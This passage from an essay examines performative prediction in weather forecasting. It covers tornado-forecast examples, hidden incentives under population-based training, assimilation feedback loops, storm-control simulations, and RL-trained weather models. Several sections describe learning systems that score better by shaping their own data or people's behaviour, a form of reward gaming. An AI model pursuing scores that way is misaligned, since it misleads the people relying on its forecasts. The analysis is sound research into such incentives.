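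Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model like this performatively stable, because retraining it on the data that result from its use would leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal model, by contrast, has the lowest expected loss once its effect on the data is included. If the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a recorded tornado as 1 and no record as 0, the expected loss is

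$$(0.2+0.4p)(1-p)^2+(0.8-0.4p)p^2=0.2+0.2p^2$$

This is lowest when $p$ is zero.

| How the developer chooses the forecast | Forecast | Rate of recorded tornadoes | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training once on old records | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.208 |
| Retraining until the forecast settles | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| Directly minimising the error in use | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |

The only accurate forecast in the table has the worst score. The forecast with the best score is that nobody will ever record a tornado, although people record one on a fifth of stormy afternoons. It scores well because spotters stay home in response, which makes recorded tornadoes rare, and rare events are easier to predict than fairly common ones.

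Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is suitably curved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends this to some cases where the model influences the data very strongly. With suitable constraints on the model, retraining can still converge if part of the signal in the data doesn't depend on the model. Neither result shows that retraining moves toward the most convenient data, and in the tornado example it moves away from them.

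### Which training methods exploit the influence

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the training method would tend to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. In the tornado example, the incentive to forecast zero is present as soon as the spotters start listening. Ordinary retraining does not reveal it, because each round treats the latest records as given.

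Krueger and colleagues tested which methods reveal such an incentive by having a simple predictor forecast two random numbers. Both had an average of zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step, which made it easier to predict. Predictors trained by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights used for most networks, almost never exploited this.

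The result changed with population-based training, which trains many predictors side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the bad forecast, although the measure of success was the same as before. Gradient descent adjusted each predictor only to reduce its current error, but the copying favoured predictors with low errors for any reason, including that their own earlier forecasts had made the task easier.

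Something similar could happen if people chose between versions of a weather model. Suppose the tornado model's developers use a version that always forecasts zero for one season and a version that forecasts one third for the next, then keep the one with the lower error. They will keep the first, whose error is 0.200, compared with 0.222 for the second. But if they score both versions on the same season, the accurate one, which forecasts one third, has the lower error. Even when the spotters follow the forecast of zero, its error on the resulting records is 0.178, compared with 0.200 for the version that forecasts zero.

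Krueger and colleagues' remedy also stops a predictor from keeping the benefits of its own influence. They moved predictors between copies of the environment, so that a different predictor inherited the easier task. This greatly reduced the problem in simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news service.

WeatherNext 2 learns by gradient descent from a fixed archive, so its training creates no incentive, even a hidden one, to influence the records. Such an incentive could arise only if developers trained or selected later versions on records that earlier forecasts had affected.

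### Forecasts inside the analyses

Data assimilation is the most direct way for a forecast to affect its own score. Suppose a thermometer correctly reads 15 degrees and the short forecast gives 17. If the assimilation procedure weights both equally, the analysis will be 16. Compared with this analysis, the forecast is wrong by one degree instead of two. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) notes that this kind of shared error makes forecasts look more skilful than they are. Comparing forecasts with measurements avoids the problem, but instruments have errors too.

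*HealDA* (2026) found that scoring forecasts against a machine-learned analysis instead of ERA5 changed their apparent skill by the equivalent of about 12 to 24 hours of lead time. This was mainly because the learned analysis was blurrier and easier to match, rather than because the forecasts had leaked into it, so ECMWF's physical ensemble scored better against it too. The paper therefore recommends comparing systems against a common reference that doesn't come from machine learning. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares physical, learned and hybrid models, scores forecasts against several analyses for a similar reason.

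These findings suggest that if a forecasting centre let each system produce its own analyses and kept the one that scored best against them, it would tend to select blurry analyses by accident. No network would need to represent this as a goal, just as none did in the population-based experiment.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) recommends regularly training AIFS on recent analyses, because these change whenever ECMWF updates its physical model. But this training adapts AIFS to the physical model's influence on the analyses, not to its own, because the short forecasts used to produce those analyses come from the physical model.

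The loop would close if a centre used an AI model for the short forecasts and later retrained it on the resulting analyses. A model that made hurricanes too weak would then pull the analyses towards weak hurricanes wherever measurements were scarce, and the next version would learn from those analyses. Measurements would limit the drift. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a related result for generative models, whose retraining stabilises if their own output makes up a small enough share of the new data. A persistent error wouldn't show that the system was aiming for weak hurricanes, since retraining can preserve a mistake without favouring it.

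### Forecasts that change what people observe and do

Forecasts also help people decide where to take measurements. For example, forecasters send aircraft to drop instruments into some hurricanes, and the readings improve the analyses. If a model fails to predict a storm over a remote ocean, there may be no flight, and the analysis will depend more on the short forecast. This could hide part of the model's error. But an extra flight improves the starting point for the next forecast, so a model might score better if its forecasts prompt more flights. Unlike in the tornado example, it isn't obvious which forecasts a live score would favour.

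Most responses to weather forecasts barely affect the weather. Evacuating Miami saves lives but doesn't weaken the hurricane. Air pollution is different, because people cause much of it and can cut it quickly. Suppose a city restricts traffic whenever the forecast pollution level is above 50, and that on still winter days the level is 40 with restrictions and 60 without them. A forecast of 60 then leads to a level of 40. A model retrained on that record will forecast 40, so there will be no restrictions and the level will be 60. With repeated retraining, the forecast will alternate between 60 and 40 indefinitely, and no single number can be right. A forecast of 60 is still the useful one, because it prompts the restrictions that reduce pollution and make the forecast wrong.

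### Using forecasts to choose interventions

Weather control would make the influence deliberate. Small changes to the atmosphere can have large effects, so a well-chosen change might prevent a disaster, and forecasts could help choose it. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested this idea on a chaotic system with only three variables. The system's state circles one of two regions, called the butterfly's wings, and crosses between them at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep it in one wing.

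One run of the system stood in for nature, and the control program received only noisy measurements of it. Every eight steps, the program used these to update three estimates of the current state, then ran a forecast from each. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the program compared it with one that didn't and used the difference to choose a small push. It applied this push to nature at each of the next seven steps. With forecasts about four circuits long and a push less than 4 per cent of the typical measurement error, nature stayed in one wing throughout 39 of 40 trials. Random pushes didn't work, and forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits rarely gave enough warning. A push ten times as large succeeded in only 21 trials.

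*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used a system of 40 variables that represent a weather quantity at points around a circle of latitude. Without control, the system had 200 extreme events in a simulated century. Strong enough pushes, guided by forecasts of four days or more, prevented nearly all of them, but random pushes again made no difference. Both studies used the same equations for nature and for the forecasts, so they avoided a major difficulty of real weather control.

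Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, applied a related method to an idealised cyclone in a realistic physical model. Their method looks for the starting state $x_0$ that minimises

$$J(x_0)=\tfrac12(x_0-x_a)^{\mathsf T}P_a^{-1}(x_0-x_a)+\tfrac12\big(r-H(x_T)\big)^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}\big(r-H(x_T)\big)$$

This is almost the cost function that forecasting centres use for data assimilation, but with a desired result, $r$, in place of the observations. Here $x_a$ is the best estimate of the present state, $x_T$ is the forecast that follows from $x_0$, and $H$ picks out the quantity to be controlled. $P_a$ describes the uncertainty in the estimate, and $R$ sets how closely the forecast should match $r$. The difference between $x_0$ and $x_a$, which in data assimilation is a correction to an estimate, is in weather control a change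 to make to the atmosphere.

The cyclone's central pressure was about 955 hPa, and the target was a weaker storm at 960. Every hour for three days, the program used a one-hour forecast to decide where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, which differed in how small an area the program could treat. Removing vapour was most effective about 250 kilometres from the centre. Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone could do this in practice, since it would mean cutting evaporation there by roughly a quarter to a half.

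Attempts to control real storms have had less success. From 1962 to 1981, the American Project Stormfury seeded hurricanes with silver iodide, but never confirmed that this weakened them. A Japanese research programme now aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses a learned weather model to look for interventions that could do this, because testing many options with a physical model takes a lot of computation. If Gwern is right that people want outcomes more than advice, interest in using forecasts this way will grow as forecasts improve.

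Weather control would also make forecasts harder to score. Miyoshi and Sun could identify false alarms by rerunning their simulated nature without the pushes, but nobody can rerun the real atmosphere. If a model predicted a flood, aircraft intervened and no flood came, the archive would show only a failed prediction. As with the pollution forecasts, a model retrained on such records would learn that the signs of a flood usually precede ordinary rain.

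### Reinforcement learning on weather models

Reinforcement learning makes a system a better candidate for agency when its outputs can change what happens next. Two weather models from 2026 use reinforcement learning, but their reward depends on how well a forecast matches fixed records.

*Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (Sener, Avati et al., 2026) describes FitzRoy, an Apple model that forecasts rain over the United States up to 24 hours ahead. The model first learns to generate realistic maps of rainfall. It then generates several maps for the same conditions, and software ranks them by how well they match the rain that fell, including how often heavy rain occurs. Training makes the higher-ranked maps more likely. Because the rain has already fallen, the model can increase its reward only by forecasting it better.

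WeatherCraft, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, goes further by rewarding the results of long rollouts. It represents each day's weather as a set of symbols and predicts the next day's set. During reinforcement learning, a rollout splits into branches that share their early days and then continue differently. Training rewards each complete forecast for correctly predicting long spells of extreme heat or cold on land. In a separate experiment, the forecasts drive an ocean model, and the reward depends on how well that model predicts extreme sea temperatures. If one branch leads to higher rewards than another from the same split, training makes the choices that began it more likely.

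Suppose a forecast of high pressure over France on Tuesday leads to a correct forecast of a heatwave the following week. The software can reward the Tuesday forecast for that later success. This weakens the argument that forecasting models get no reward for using one output as a means to another. In principle, WeatherCraft could learn to make Tuesday's forecast slightly worse if that improved the heatwave forecast. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits this, and the measured gains were small. The score for land extremes, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.006.

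However, forecasting a heatwave can't cause or prevent one in the archive. Any planning that WeatherCraft learned would therefore be about how to construct a forecast, not how to change the weather. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how the usual reinforcement learning vocabulary can obscure this difference. It calls the forecaster an agent and its forecast an action, even though the forecast has no effect on the true future that follows.

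*ARROW* (2025) adds a separate scheduler that uses reinforcement learning to choose the sequence of steps in a rollout. Unlike WeatherNext 2, the scheduler chooses between ways of producing a forecast, but its choices also affect only the forecast. *Zephyrus-R1* (Bartlett, Roj and Moore, 2026) trains language models to use tools and write weather reports, and rewards them for agreeing with reports from the US National Weather Service. If the reward instead depended on how many readers followed the reports' advice, the models could increase it by changing people's behaviour as well as by describing the weather.

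### When the whole system becomes an agent

Under Kenton's adaptation test, a model together with its training already counts as an agent that aims at a good score, even when the archive is fixed. A further test would show whether it also aims to influence the records. Suppose the tornado spotters stopped listening to forecasts but still happened to record tornadoes on a third of stormy afternoons. Retraining would leave the forecast at one third, because it responds only to the recorded rate and not to what causes it. A process that directly minimised the error in use would raise its forecast from zero to one third, because forecasting zero would no longer keep the spotters at home. That change would show that this process, unlike retraining, had been using its influence on the records.

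Other criteria find an agent at different points, as the table shows.

| Criterion | When it first counts the whole system as an agent |
|---|---|
| It adapts when its score changes | When training on a fixed archive, with the score as its goal |
| It does some things as means to others | Faintly in multi-step training, more clearly when rewards depend on long rollouts, and fully when the developer selects forecasts for their effect on the records |
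| A goal about the world helps to predict its outputs | When its outputs can affect that part of the world and tend to favour one result |
| It carries out the action it has calculated | When software applies the interventions without waiting for a person |
| It returns the world to a target after a disturbance | When the interventions reliably keep the weather within a chosen range, although this criterion also covers things that are not agents |
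| It can handle many kinds of task, as the AI Agent Index requires | Not at any of these stages, if it can only control storms |
| It has norms of its own | Not at any of these stages, because people choose the target |

The criterion about predicting outputs from a goal needs particular care. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem rules out goals that a system can't affect, but once spotters listen to the forecasts, the forecaster can affect the tornado record, so the theorem no longer rules out a goal about that record. A forecaster that always forecasts zero then gets the highest possible score for having the goal of minimizing recorded tornadoes, and so does a broken program that can only output zero.

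The forecasting network in a weather control system could be the same frozen network that supplies the rain icons in a phone app. Changing Sawada and colleagues' target from 960 hPa to 940 hPa would make the program search for ways to strengthen the cyclone, with no change to the weather model.
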